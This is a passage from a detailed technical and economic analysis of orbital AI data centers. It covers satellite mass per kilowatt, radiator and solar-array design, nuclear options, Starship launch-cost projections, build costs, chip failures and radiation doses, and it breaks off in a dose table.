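Turyshev's array and radiator together weigh 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt. He adds 5 to 30 kilograms per kilowatt for the rest of the satellite, for a total of 34 to 59. The array and radiator would still weigh 22.8 kilograms per kilowatt if nothing aged, no electricity were lost, and the radiator absorbed no heat from outside.

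The weight of the rest of the satellite is the least certain. For a 100-kilowatt satellite, Turyshev allows 300 to 2,000 kilograms for packaging and cooling the computers, 200 to 700 for the structure and its folding mechanisms, 80 to 500 for propulsion and fuel, and 20 to 400 for radiation shielding. With smaller items and a safety margin, this comes to between 7 and 40 kilograms per kilowatt, so the upper end for the whole satellite at this size is closer to 70 than to 59. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy unit weighs a little over 3 kilograms per kilowatt, so SpaceX's packaging could be near the bottom of Turyshev's range if that figure includes the same parts.

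The total of 34 to 59 kilograms leaves out spare capacity. In August, Turyshev included a reserve satellite, repair robots and a stock of parts, which raised the total to about 50 to 75 kilograms per kilowatt.

The next table shows how much each major assumption matters. It uses the ranges Turyshev gives for existing or plausible technology and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Turyshev's value | Range | Mass of that part, per kilowatt |
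|---|---|---|---|
| Output of solar array | 100 W per kg | 30–165 W per kg | 56–10 kg |
| Temperature of radiator | 77°C | 27–127°C | 31–6.5 kg |
| Weight of radiator | 5 kg per m² | 2–10 kg per m² | 5–25 kg |
| Rest of satellite | none fixed | | 5–30 kg |

The solar array has the widest range of mass, although nobody would build an orbital data center with the heaviest panels in that range. Overhead that raises total power by 10 percent also makes the array, batteries and radiator each 10 percent heavier, which adds about 3 kilograms per kilowatt in total.

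Real satellites in the orbits that the FCC has authorized would probably need more than 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt for power and cooling. Computing through eclipses adds at least 2 to 6 kilograms of batteries, and a radiator cool enough for Rubin chips adds 4 to 9, bringing the total to about 35 to 45. Turyshev reached a similar figure in a separate paper comparing solar and nuclear power. *Should Space Data Centers Run on Solar Panels, Nuclear Reactors, or Both?* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that the panels, batteries and radiators in that paper weigh 43 tons per megawatt, including 6.46 tons of batteries for eclipses of up to 21 minutes. A cooler radiator probably accounts for most of the remaining difference from 29.4 kilograms, because Tomaswick mentions a limit of 320 kelvin (47°C) for cooling the processors.

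### Is cooling free, or impossible?

Cooling costs money in orbit, even though space is cold, because a vacuum insulates hardware just as it keeps coffee hot in a flask. SatNews' *The Economic Mirage* (2026) describes space as "an insulator, not a coolant", and *The Physics Challenges Holding Back Orbital Data Centers* (Griessel, 2026) lists heat management among the main obstacles. An orbital data center avoids the water and chillers of a ground facility, but it has to carry a large radiator into orbit and run pumps to move heat to the radiator.

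That doesn't make cooling impossible. In Turyshev's example, the radiator weighs less than the solar array and has less than half its area. If SpaceX can plausibly unfold the array, the radiator should be plausible too.

A radiator at room temperature or above emits several times as much heat from the same area as those on the International Space Station, which the ammonia coolant leaves at about −40°C. Much of the pessimism about radiator mass comes from the station's radiators, which engineers designed in the 1990s for a crewed outpost. They shed only about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought. At that rate, a kilowatt of computing would need 96 kilograms of radiator, more than the whole satellite in Turyshev's estimate.

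Forethought estimates that thin carbon-fiber panels radiating from both sides could shed about 175 watts per kilogram at 20°C and 360 at 40°C. With 25 percent overhead, that means 7 or 3.5 kilograms of radiator per kilowatt of IT power. Turyshev's assumptions imply 100 watts per kilogram, or 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt with the same overhead. Forethought's optimistic estimates and Turyshev's skeptical one therefore differ by about 5 to 9 kilograms per kilowatt, out of a total of at least 34.

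The evidence so far fits Turyshev's figure better. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center has tested carbon-composite radiators on the ground, and Forethought infers from the results that a complete system would radiate around 90 watts per kilogram. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has flown its type of radiator at the size a data center needs. Its lighter panels also leave less margin for damage. Forethought adds 50 percent to the mass of the panels for pumps, coolant loops and pipes, while Turyshev's 5 kilograms per square meter also covers puncture protection.

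Punctures matter because the number to expect grows with the area of the radiator and the length of the mission. Turyshev gives the chance that a radiator gets through without any as:

chance of no puncture = e^(−rate × area × years)

A large radiator will almost certainly need several separate coolant loops, with valves to close off a damaged section before the coolant escapes. In Turyshev's August paper, a 25-kilogram module that uses 5 kilowatts warms by about 0.4 degrees per second when its cooling fails, which uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. The satellite therefore has to cut its power automatically within seconds.

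Forethought estimates that radiators make up 8 to 13 percent of an orbital data center's mass and 2 to 4.5 percent of its cost, which is less than the cost of cooling a ground data center over a comparable period. It also considers a worst case in which radiators are 60 percent of the mass. At the launch prices Forethought considers most likely, old-fashioned radiators would add $3.5 billion per gigawatt, slightly more than the roughly $3 billion for cooling on the ground.

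Forethought's conclusion that cooling is manageable still holds with Turyshev's heavier radiator. Its claim that cooling could be cheaper in orbit than on Earth is much less certain, because it depends on low launch prices and on panels that nobody has flown.

### The radiator on SpaceX's satellite

Schock's description of AI1 lists a radiator of 110 square meters, which seems small. By Forethought's formula, a panel that radiates from both sides sheds about 1,150 watts per square meter at 60°C, the highest temperature that Gaalema and colleagues think a Rubin chip can tolerate at full speed. A panel of 110 square meters would therefore shed about 126 kilowatts, enough for about 100 kilowatts of computing plus 25 percent overhead.

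If the computers use 150 kilowatts, the satellite has to shed nearly 190 kilowatts of heat. That would take about 165 square meters of radiator at 60°C, or a radiator of the original size at about 91°C. SpaceX may have enlarged the radiator when it enlarged the panels, Kyber Galaxy may tolerate hotter coolant than the ground version, or the 150 kilowatts may be a brief peak. The published figures are consistent only if one of these explanations is true or the overhead is much smaller.

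The weight of the solar panels is also uncertain. Forethought calculates that the panels on the third-generation Starlink satellite produce 91 watts per kilogram. At that rate, 250 kilowatts of panels would weigh about 2.7 tons, or 18 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. Gaalema and colleagues estimate 50 watts per kilogram for the same Starlink panels, which would raise the weight to 5 tons, or 33 kilograms per kilowatt. These two outside estimates differ by more than the radiator estimates do. Turyshev's estimate for the complete satellite is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, which would give a total weight of between 5 and 9 tons.

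### Designs that could be much lighter

Gaalema and colleagues propose removing most of the separate structure by building the satellite out of panels about 1.7 meters square, each of which produces and uses one kilowatt. The front of each panel is a sheet of solar cells, the back is a radiator, and the chips sit in between. A vacuum gap keeps most of the cells' heat away from the chips.

The back of each panel is a vapor chamber, a flat, sealed container with a little water inside. The water evaporates where the chips heat it, spreads out as vapor, condenses on the cooler parts of the panel and returns through a wick. This distributes the heat across the panel without pumps. Each panel has to be large enough to collect a kilowatt of sunlight, so its back has enough area to shed the heat at a low temperature. The chips would run at about 40°C instead of 85 to 90°C, which by the same estimates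 saves about 4 percent of the energy per token.

Gaalema and colleagues calculate that 16,000 of these panels, in a strip 20 meters wide and 2.2 kilometers long, would provide 16 megawatts and weigh 150 tons, light enough for a single Starship to launch. That is about 9.4 kilograms per kilowatt, between a sixth and a quarter of Turyshev's figures. Much of the weight saving comes from solar cells that use the radiator as their support and could produce about 500 watts per kilogram.

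This design is so far only a concept on paper, and it needs custom versions of every major component, including the chips, and solar cells that combine thin silicon with a layer of perovskite, a newer light-absorbing material. Gaalema and colleagues also assume that the satellite never enters the Earth's shadow at 1,000 kilometers, but *Eclipse-minimising sun-synchronous orbits in a mean-Sun rotating frame* finds 130 hours of eclipse a year at that altitude. Adding batteries for a 13-minute eclipse would raise the mass by about 2 to 4 kilograms per kilowatt, assuming the same overhead as Turyshev's, which is a large increase for such a light design. Even at twice the estimated mass, though, the satellite would be far lighter than a conventional one.

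*Powering AI From Space, at Scale* (Penn Engineering, 2026) describes a different design from the University of Pennsylvania, in which thousands of computing nodes hang along cables and solar panels branch off them like leaves. Gravity is slightly stronger at the lower end of a long vertical cable, and the outward pull is stronger at the upper end, so the cable stays taut and upright by itself. Gaalema and colleagues describe versions of about 2 and 20 megawatts on cables tens of kilometers long, where the pressure of sunlight helps keep the panels pointed at the Sun.

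A cable can replace rigid beams and some of the steering equipment, but each node still needs its own panels and radiator. In Turyshev's budget for a 100-kilowatt satellite, structure and steering together weigh about 2 to 8 kilograms per kilowatt, which is the most a tethered design could save on them before counting the cable's mass. The Pennsylvania design may have other advantages, such as keeping many computers close together without using fuel, but it saves less mass than the combined panels do.

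### Nuclear power

A fission reactor works in the dark, so it would replace both the solar panels and the batteries. According to Tomaswick, Turyshev's paper finds that a compact reactor system would be about 10 tons per megawatt lighter than today's standard solar arrays. That would cut nearly a quarter from the solar version's 43 tons.

The reactor also needs cooling. Tomaswick gives its efficiency as 25 percent, so a reactor supplying 1.25 megawatts of electricity would also produce 3.75 megawatts of waste heat. Because this heat comes out at about 700 kelvin, Turyshev's radiator formula gives an area of only about 365 square meters. The computers need a separate, much cooler radiator, only about 6 percent smaller than the one on the solar version.

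Reactors also emit gamma rays and neutrons that can disrupt the chips. Designers can put a dense shield next to the reactor and use a long boom to keep the reactor away from the computers, but the added weight of the shield, boom and cables cancels part of the reactor's weight advantage.

Better solar arrays could eliminate the rest of the mass difference. If the solar design in that comparison has the same 16.9-ton array as the one in *Orbital Data Centers*, raising its output from 100 to about 245 watts per kilogram would save 10 tons. Forethought's stripped-down silicon array, at 189 watts per kilogram, would save about 8. At an altitude of 1,450 kilometers, the satellite would never be in shadow and would need no batteries. An array of about 127 watts per kilogram would then be enough to eliminate the difference, and Turyshev's range for existing spacecraft extends to 165 watts per kilogram.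 But the higher orbit has more radiation and debris, and Starmind has no permission to use it.

Nuclear power has a clearer advantage when the satellite has to survive a long power failure. Tomaswick considers a case where the main power source fails for 24 hours and the satellite must keep 20 percent of its power. That takes about 6 megawatt-hours, more than ten times what a 21-minute eclipse requires, so a design with only one power source would need a much larger battery. Combining 80 percent nuclear with 20 percent solar would bring the weight to about 36 tons, roughly a third of what either source alone would weigh. Few AI data centers would need to meet this requirement, since other satellites could take over their work.

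No space reactor large enough for a one-megawatt orbital data center is close to ready. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) notes that KRUSTY, a test of a small space reactor, demonstrated a kilowatt-class system. The data center would need a reactor roughly a thousand times as powerful, whereas SpaceX already makes solar arrays in large numbers for Starlink.

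## The price of launching and building the satellites

An operator pays for every kilogram of a satellite twice, once to build it and once to launch it. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev put both payments into a single condition that an orbital data center has to meet to compete with one on Earth:

(launch cost + build cost) × mass per kilowatt + links + operations ≤ cost on Earth

Launch and build costs are in dollars per kilogram, and the last three terms are in dollars per kilowatt of IT power. Build cost covers materials, assembly, testing, rejected parts and a share of the design work. Links are the equipment or relay service that connects the satellite to the ground. Operations include insurance and disposal.

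Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes that the satellite works without interruption for its whole planned life.

### The allowance per kilogram

Turyshev uses 40 kilograms per kilowatt as a representative mass. If a ground data center costs $10,000 per kilowatt, building and launching the satellites can cost at most $10,000 ÷ 40 = $250 per kilogram to match it. The limit rises to $500 per kilogram if the ground data center costs $20,000 per kilowatt, and to $1,000 if it costs $40,000. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on links and operations lowers the limit by $25 per kilogram.

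Those deductions can be large. Nishball and colleagues estimate that running a 30.5-kilowatt satellite from the ground costs $4,167 a month in 2026, or about $1,640 a year per kilowatt. At 10.3 percent interest, five years of these costs have a present value of about $6,200 per kilowatt, which reduces the allowance by $154. They expect the cost to fall by more than half by the mid-2030s as more satellites share the same control centers, which would lower the deduction to about $65.

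The $10,000 to $40,000 covers the building, cooling, power distribution and electrical equipment on the site. Turyshev defines the ground cost once with electricity and once without it, but his figures come from construction cost guides, which almost certainly exclude it. Adding five years of electricity would raise the allowance by about $78 per kilogram.

The lower half of the range is more realistic. Nishball and colleagues expect most new sites to cost between $12,000 and $20,000 per kilowatt, and none of their estimates comes close to $40,000. The earlier budget of $9,900 per kilowatt gives $248 per kilogram, and the budget of $16,600 for places where power and buildings are scarce gives $415.

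A lighter satellite can afford a higher price per kilogram:

| Mass per kilowatt | Allowance at $10,000 per kW | At $20,000 | At $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 kg (top of Turyshev's range) | $169 per kg | $339 | $678 |
| 40 kg | $250 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 34 kg (bottom of his range) | $294 | $588 | $1,176 |
| 20 kg | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 9.4 kg (Gaalema and colleagues' panel design) | $1,064 | $2,128 | $4,255 |

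Halving the satellite's mass doubles the allowance, but it halves the total cost only if the lighter satellite costs no more per kilogram to build. Launch cost scales with mass, but construction cost may not, because thin solar cells and carbon-fiber radiators can cost more per kilogram than the heavier parts they replace.

### What Falcon 9 charges

Falcon 9, which launches most of SpaceX's satellites today, is far too expensive. Turyshev uses a list price of $74 million for up to 22,000 kilograms to low orbit, or about $3,360 per kilogram. That is 3.4 to 13.5 times his allowance, not counting the cost of the satellite. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch alone would cost about $134,000 per kilowatt, around four times as much as the computing equipment.

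Other sources give different prices for the same rocket. *The $200/kg Threshold* (2026), an analysis of launch prices and orbital data centers, uses the $69.75 million listed on SpaceX's price sheet, or about $3,170 per kilogram. That figure assumes a load of 22,000 kilograms, which the analysis notes is the most Falcon 9 can lift when SpaceX discards the whole rocket. Missions that recover the booster or go to a higher orbit carry less. Customers with small satellites pay $7,000 per kilogram for a shared flight to a sun-synchronous orbit, a type that includes the dawn-dusk orbit.

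Nishball and colleagues use $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram for Falcon 9, and Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500. These figures are below Falcon 9's list price but fit that of the larger Falcon Heavy, which costs $97 million for up to 63,800 kilograms, or $1,520 per kilogram. They could also be estimates of what SpaceX itself spends. Even $1,500 is at least three times the launch price at which a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt could compete with realistic ground costs, so the case for orbit depends on Starship.

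### Starship in December 2026

Starship consists of a booster and an upper stage, which is also called Starship or simply the ship. SpaceX wants to catch both with the arms of the launch tower and fly them again. Starship has flown 15 times. The first 13 flights were deliberately suborbital, according to *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026).

Flight 14 narrowly reached orbit on 28 September after one of the ship's six engines shut down early. A SpaceX spokesman told viewers that the ship would not go to orbit, but the controllers then changed their minds. David (2026), in *SpaceX Report*, reprints the company's account that the other five engines burned longer to compensate and a single engine later pushed the ship into orbit. The ship released 26 Starlink V3 satellites, its first useful cargo. The booster also had trouble with several engines and came down in the Gulf, as planned.

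SpaceX hoped to recover both stages for the first time on Flight 15, on 13 November. It called off the booster catch for safety reasons and let the booster splash down offshore (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights. The ship flew for 22.5 hours before the tower caught it on 14 November (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

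SpaceX has recovered each stage, but never both from the same flight. It had reflown one booster by May, according to Forethought. The ship is harder to reuse because it returns from orbital speed, which heats its underside to more than 1,400°C. Musk has called a reusable heat shield the biggest remaining problem. SpaceX caught a ship in November, so it can for the first time inspect a heat shield that has come back from orbit to the launch pad. The repairs that heat shield needs will be better evidence about cost than the catch.

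Starship's payload capacity is still partly a target. SpaceX's stock market prospectus in June gave 100 tons for V3, the reusable version now flying, and potentially 200 tons for a later V4. *The $200/kg Threshold* describes both figures as design goals and says that every published Starship price is a projection, not an offer. In the prospectus, SpaceX also expects Starship to eventually cut launch costs by at least 99 percent from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which would mean $185 or less.

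On SpaceX's August earnings call, Musk predicted that in about a year Starship would make "at least one flight a day, possibly more" (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). The launch planned for late August took place a month late, and SpaceX first caught a ship in November. Starship flew three times between 24 July and 13 November, so reaching daily flights by next August would require a roughly fiftyfold increase in the flight rate in nine months.

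### How forecasters estimate Starship's cost

One method adds up the cost of a single flight:

cost per kilogram = (booster cost ÷ its flights + ship cost ÷ its flights + cost of each flight) ÷ payload

Forethought's figures imply $60 million for a booster and $30 million for a ship. Forethought adds $5 million per flight for propellant, ground crews and repairs. If each stage flies ten times, a flight costs $6 million + $3 million + $5 million = $14 million, or $93 per kilogram with a payload of 150 tons. The last column of the table below shows the same calculation for a payload of 100 tons, the figure SpaceX gives for V3.

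| Flights per booster / ship | Cost per flight | Forethought's cost per kg | With 100 tons of payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | $95 million | $475 (200 tons) | |
| 10 / 1 | $41 million | $228 (180 tons) | |
| 10 / 10 | $14 million | $93 (150 tons) | $140 |
| 25 / 25 | $7.6 million | $51 (150 tons) | $76 |
| 50 / 50 | $4.8 million | $32 (150 tons) | $48 |
| 100 / 100 | $2.9 million | $19 (150 tons) | $29 |

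Flying each stage ten times instead of once saves $382 per kilogram, and flying it a hundred times saves only another $74. Reuse cannot bring the cost below about $13 per kilogram, which covers propellant and ground operations.

The repair estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. The Space Shuttle was partly reusable, but its permanent workforce and refurbishment made it more than ten times as expensive per kilogram as the expendable Saturn V. If Starship's repairs and operations cost $20 million per flight instead of $5 million, and each stage flew ten times, launch would cost $193 per kilogram, about twice Forethought's figure. The formula also leaves out development costs, lost rockets and profit.

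The other method is to extrapolate from past prices, as Google did for Project Suncatcher, its plan for satellites that carry its own AI chips. According to *The $200/kg Threshold*, Google found that SpaceX's price per kilogram fell by about 20 percent each time the total mass it had launched doubled. If that trend continued from Falcon Heavy's price, the price would fall below $200 per kilogram in about 2035, after SpaceX had launched another 370,000 tons. That would take around 1,800 Starship flights carrying 200 tons each. If SpaceX launched about 70 percent less mass, the price would fall to around $300 per kilogram.

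Launch costs have historically fallen at a similar rate on average. A study in *PNAS Nexus* of 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025 found a fall of 21.2 percent per doubling. But costs fell in jumps, when new rockets appeared, and barely improved between the 1970s and 2000, so a smooth curve is a poor guide to the price in any particular year.

Using the curve here is also somewhat circular. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 370,000 tons would be more than 9 gigawatts of orbital data centers, and it is hard to think of another cargo that large. Prices would follow the curve only if somebody launched most of that mass while launches were still too expensive. SpaceX might do so, because it pays its own launch cost rather than the price it charges customers.

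The gap between cost and price could last for some time. Forethought thinks that Starship's closest competitors are three to five years behind. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tons, and the company has shelved its work on a reusable upper stage. China does not expect its Long March 9 to fly before 2030. If launches cost SpaceX $93 per kilogram and it charged competitors $250, Nishball and colleagues' figure for Starship in the future, a competitor's satellites would cost about $6,300 more per kilowatt than SpaceX's, or nearly two-thirds of the $9,900 budget.

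### What the $250, $200 and $50 thresholds compare

Three launch prices often appear in the press as break-even points for orbital data centers. All three concern only the cost of energy.

Forethought estimates that a kilowatt of continuous solar power costs as much in orbit as off the grid on Earth when launch costs $250 per kilogram. A Starlink-type array costs about $1,200 and weighs 17.6 kilograms per kilowatt, so launching it at that price adds about $4,400, for a total of $5,590. Forethought estimates the same total for solar panels, batteries and a backup gas turbine on the ground. A ground system without gas needs enough batteries for several cloudy days and costs $20,307. Compared with that system, the array would break even at a launch price of nearly $1,100 per kilogram.

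But the ground equipment lasts longer than the array. Spreading its cost over 15 years and the array's over five, both at 10.3 percent interest, lowers the threshold from $250 to about $92.

Forethought estimates that at a launch price of $50 per kilogram, solar power in orbit would cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than any source available on Earth today. For a data center that now pays 8.7 cents, this would cut the total cost of computing by only a few percent, before counting the cost of the satellite's radiator, structure and other parts.

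Google's figure of $200 per kilogram comes from comparing the yearly cost of launching a satellite with the yearly electricity bill of a data center on Earth. Google states that the comparison is incomplete, and it leaves out costs such as the solar panels. The result also depends on the satellite's mass per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launch at $200 per kilogram costs $8,000 per kilowatt, or $1,600 a year over five years without interest, which is almost twice the $823 electricity bill in the earlier example. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, the two would be nearly equal.

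Fuller comparisons put the required launch price lower. Forethought expects an entire orbital data center to match the cost of one on the ground at about $100 per kilogram. *The $200/kg Threshold* estimates that broad competition with ground data centers requires $50 to $150 per kilogram. Its reference satellite weighs 41.4 kilograms per kilowatt and costs $8,000 per kilowatt to build. At $200 per kilogram, launch adds $8,280 per kilowatt, for a total of $16,280, compared with $10,000 to $14,000 for a typical data center building. Launch would have to fall to $145 per kilogram to bring the total down to $14,000, and to $48 to bring it down to $10,000.

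### What it costs to build the satellite

Cheap rockets do nothing for the build cost, and estimates of it differ much more than estimates of Starship's cost do.

In Nishball and colleagues' example for 2026, a 30.5-kilowatt satellite costs $3.1 million without its computing equipment. Launch accounts for $1.6 million, which leaves about $1.5 million for construction, or $49,000 per kilowatt. That is more than Turyshev's highest ground cost, so a satellite built at this price could not compete even if the launch were free.

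Forethought does not publish a build cost per kilowatt, but one can be estimated from its totals. Its $100-per-kilogram scenario costs $35 billion per gigawatt, of which $25.6 billion is IT hardware. The remaining $9.4 billion covers launch and construction, including a 38 percent surcharge because dead chips cannot be replaced. Without that surcharge, launch and construction cost about $6,800 per kilowatt. Other figures in the analysis suggest a mass of 35 to 44 kilograms per kilowatt, which puts launch at $3,500 to $4,400 per kilowatt and construction at about $2,400 to $3,300.

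| Estimate | Build cost per kilowatt, without chips | Build cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues, technology of 2026 | $49,000 | $1,300–1,700 |
| *The $200/kg Threshold* | $8,000 | $193 |
| Forethought (implied) | $2,400–3,300 | $55–95 |

The per-kilogram figures for Nishball and colleagues depend on the assumption that their launch bill uses their own price of $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram, which gives a mass of 29 to 37 kilograms per kilowatt. That agrees fairly well with Turyshev's range, so the estimates differ almost entirely in the cost of manufacturing a satellite rather than in its mass.

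Part of the gap comes from the difference between making a few satellites now and making thousands later. Design and testing cost about the same however many satellites are built. If they cost $1 billion, they would add $1 million to the cost of each satellite in a run of 1,000, but only $10,000 in a run of 100,000.

The choice of parts affects the price even more. Traditional solar cells for spacecraft cost $50 to $100 per watt, according to Forethought, and the silicon cells on Starlink satellites cost 20 to 50 cents. A kilowatt of computing needs about 1.7 kilowatts of panels by Turyshev's formula, so traditional cells alone would cost at least $85,000. Nishball and colleagues put the cost of the International Space Station's radiators at $340 million to $500 million for 70 kilowatts of heat, or at least $4.9 million per kilowatt. Neither price is a realistic estimate for a mass-produced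 satellite, but they show how far the industry's usual costs exceed what an orbital data center can afford.

Starlink is the best evidence that such costs can fall. SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, about seven a day, and Forethought thinks much of the factory equipment could also make orbital data centers. But it warns against treating these as Starlink satellites with more computers, so Starlink's production rate doesn't establish what they would cost. The data centers produce far more heat, need heavier wiring to feed rows of chips, and pack the electronics more densely than anyone has tried in space.

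At $9,900 per kilowatt, a Starmind satellite with 150 kilowatts of IT power has a budget of about $1.5 million for construction, launch and five years of operation. Its computing equipment would cost another $4.8 million at ground prices. No published source gives the satellite's mass, but at 40 kilograms per kilowatt it would weigh 6 tons. Launch would cost about $560,000 at $93 per kilogram, and operations would cost about $390,000 at the mid-2030s rate. SpaceX would have around $540,000 left, or $90 per kilogram, to build a spacecraft with more solar power than the International Space Station.

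Only Forethought's implied figure is that low. The $193 in *The $200/kg Threshold* would put the satellite more than $600,000 over budget. The $16,600 budget for scarce power and buildings would leave about $260 per kilogram for construction, enough to cover the $193. If Starship flies cheaply, whether orbit costs less than the ground will depend on how cheaply SpaceX can build satellites and how expensive ground data centers become. These calculations assume that investors accept the same 10.3 percent return in orbit as on the ground.

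### Launches for a gigawatt and for a million satellites

At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, satellites with one gigawatt of IT power weigh 40,000 tons in total, about the same as 6,700 Starmind satellites. The table shows how many launches that takes if every rocket is full.

| Cargo | Starship, 100 tons | Starship, 150 tons | Starship, 200 tons | Falcon 9, 22 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW at 9.4 kg per kW | 94 | 63 | 47 | 427 |
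| 1 GW at 34 kg per kW | 340 | 227 | 170 | 1,545 |
| 1 GW at 40 kg per kW | 400 | 267 | 200 | 1,818 |
| 1 GW at 59 kg per kW | 590 | 393 | 295 | 2,682 |
| Full Starmind, 150 GW at 40 kg per kW | 60,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 273,000 |

These numbers are minimums. Folded solar wings and radiators are bulky, so satellites may fill the cargo bay before they reach the weight limit. A rocket also carries less to Starmind's higher orbits than to the lowest ones.

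Turyshev's larger example uses the lower of two projections for US data centers, in which average demand grows by 17 gigawatts between 2023 and 2028. Meeting that growth in orbit would take 170,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. A satellite of that size weighs around 4 tons, or nearly 6 at the top of Turyshev's range. With four on each Falcon 9, 170,000 satellites need 42,500 launches, or 8,500 a year for five years. Press coverage has put the five-year total at about 9,000 launches, probably because someone mistook a yearly rate for the total. SpaceX's Falcon 9 reached about 165 launches in 2025.

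A full Starmind constellation would weigh about 6 million tons. With 150 tons per flight, Starship would have to fly about eight times a day from the middle of 2027 until the final deadline in November 2040. If SpaceX only just met each of the FCC's deadlines, it would have to launch half of the satellites in the last two years, at 27 flights a day. If each stage lasted for ten flights, SpaceX would need 4,000 boosters and 4,000 ships. At $93 per kilogram, the launches would cost around $560 billion, much less than the $4.8 trillion of computing equipment on board.

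Musk's one flight a day, with 150 tons per flight, would put up about 9,100 satellites a year, so launching a million would take 110 years. With 200 tons per flight, daily launches from August 2027 would deliver the 100,000 satellites due by November 2035 just in time. In the May filing for its stock market listing, which Nishball and colleagues quote, SpaceX gave a long-term goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt and 150 tons per flight, that would take 73 Starship flights a day.

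Forethought wrote in May that the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses US rocket launches, had limited Starship to 145 flights a year from all its sites. At 150 tons per flight, that is enough to launch about half a gigawatt of orbital data centers a year. Forethought thinks the limit would have to rise at least 35-fold for orbital data centers to provide a substantial share of the world's computing, and it expects the current administration to be willing to raise it.

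The launch counts also cover only the first set of satellites. If each one lasts five years, SpaceX will have to start replacing the earliest in 2032, eight years before the final deadline.

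## Failures, ageing and the replacement of chips in orbit

The budget of $9,900 per kilowatt assumes that a satellite works at full power for five years. In practice chips fail, radiation damages them, solar panels produce less power over time, and some satellites stop working altogether. An operator who can't send a technician has to launch spare capacity, accept less computing, or find a way to repair hardware in orbit.

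### The lifetime penalty

Turyshev combines everything that can permanently end a satellite's working life into one yearly loss rate, λ. If the rate stays constant, the share of satellites still working after t years is e^(−λt). Averaging that share over a planned life of T years gives the factor by which losses raise the cost of each unit of computing:

lifetime penalty = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

With a loss rate of 10 percent a year and a planned life of five years, λT is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.607) ≈ 1.27. The fleet delivers 79 percent of the computing it would without losses, so each unit of computing costs 27 percent more. At a loss rate of 20 percent a year, the penalty is 1.58.

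Turyshev applies the penalty to the cost of the satellite without its chips. But when a satellite fails, its chips are lost too, and they cost about three times as much as the rest of the budget. The table below therefore applies the penalty to the cost of the satellite and its chips. It uses the earlier worked example, in which a kilowatt of computing on the ground costs $11,230 a year, including $8,595 for the computing equipment.

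| Satellites lost per year | Lifetime penalty over five years | Budget left to build, launch and operate the satellite, per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | $9,900 |
| 1% | 1.03 | $8,900 |
| 3% | 1.08 | $6,900 |
| 5% | 1.13 | $5,000 |
| 10% | 1.27 | $900 |
| 20% | 1.58 | none |

The table somewhat favours computers on the ground, because it assumes that they never stop. Even so, a loss rate of 10 percent a year would leave almost no money for the satellite. In his August paper, Turyshev set a target of 1 to 3 percent a year for a 100-kilowatt satellite.

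Showing that satellites are this reliable takes a large fleet or many years. If none fail, the highest plausible annual failure rate (with 95 percent confidence) is about 3 divided by the number of satellite-years observed. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 satellite-years without a failure. SpaceX could collect those in one year with 300 satellites, but a startup with ten would need 30 years.

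### Chips that nobody can replace

Chips can also fail inside a satellite that otherwise works. Forethought takes its failure rate from a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs at Meta, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, 17 percent of the GPUs would be affected in a year if each failure affected a different one. Forethought uses about 9 percent, so it presumably counts only failures of the GPUs themselves.

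Technicians can replace failed chips on the ground, but in orbit the losses accumulate. At an annual failure rate of 9 percent, about 38 percent of the chips (1 − 0.91⁵) would have failed after five years, leaving a Starmind satellite with about 45 of its original 72 GPUs.

Forethought accounts for this by adding 38 percent to the cost of launch and of all hardware other than chips. That is too much in one respect, because the loss reaches 38 percent only at the end of the five years. The average loss over that period is about 20 percent, which an operator could make up for with about 25 percent more hardware.

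However, Forethought adds nothing for the dead chips themselves, reasoning that a ground operator has to buy replacements too. In the cluster that Nishball and colleagues priced, the service contract costs less than 2 percent as much as the servers. Either far fewer than 9 percent of GPUs need replacing each year, or the manufacturer replaces most of them under warranty. If the warranty is the explanation, an operator in orbit loses chips that a ground operator would get replaced for free. Adding 25 percent to the cost of the satellite alone lowers the $9,900 budget to about $7,900, and adding it to the cost of the chips as well lowers the budget to about $1,400.

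Turyshev is more optimistic about chips. His August paper assumes that 12 percent of 5-kilowatt computer modules fail each year. A module of that size would hold two or three GPUs like those in Kyber Galaxy, which implies an annual failure rate of around 5 percent per GPU.

Neither estimate is based on data from orbit. Forethought points out that the absence of dust and humidity in satellites might reduce failures, but that radiation and temperature swings could make them more common than on the ground. Nishball and colleagues list faults that need a person to fix them among the unsolved problems.

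### Cumulative radiation damage

Radiation slowly damages transistors until they leak current and eventually stop working. Engineers measure the absorbed dose in rads, or in krads (thousands of rads). The dose depends on altitude and shielding:

| Orbit | Aluminum shielding | Dose over five years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 550 km, sun-synchronous | 10 mm | 0.75 krad | Forethought |
| 600 km, dawn-dusk | a few mm | about 5 krad | Turyshev |
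| 800 km | 10 mm | 5–10 krad | Forethought |
| 1,200 km | a few mm | 12–20 krad | Turyshev |

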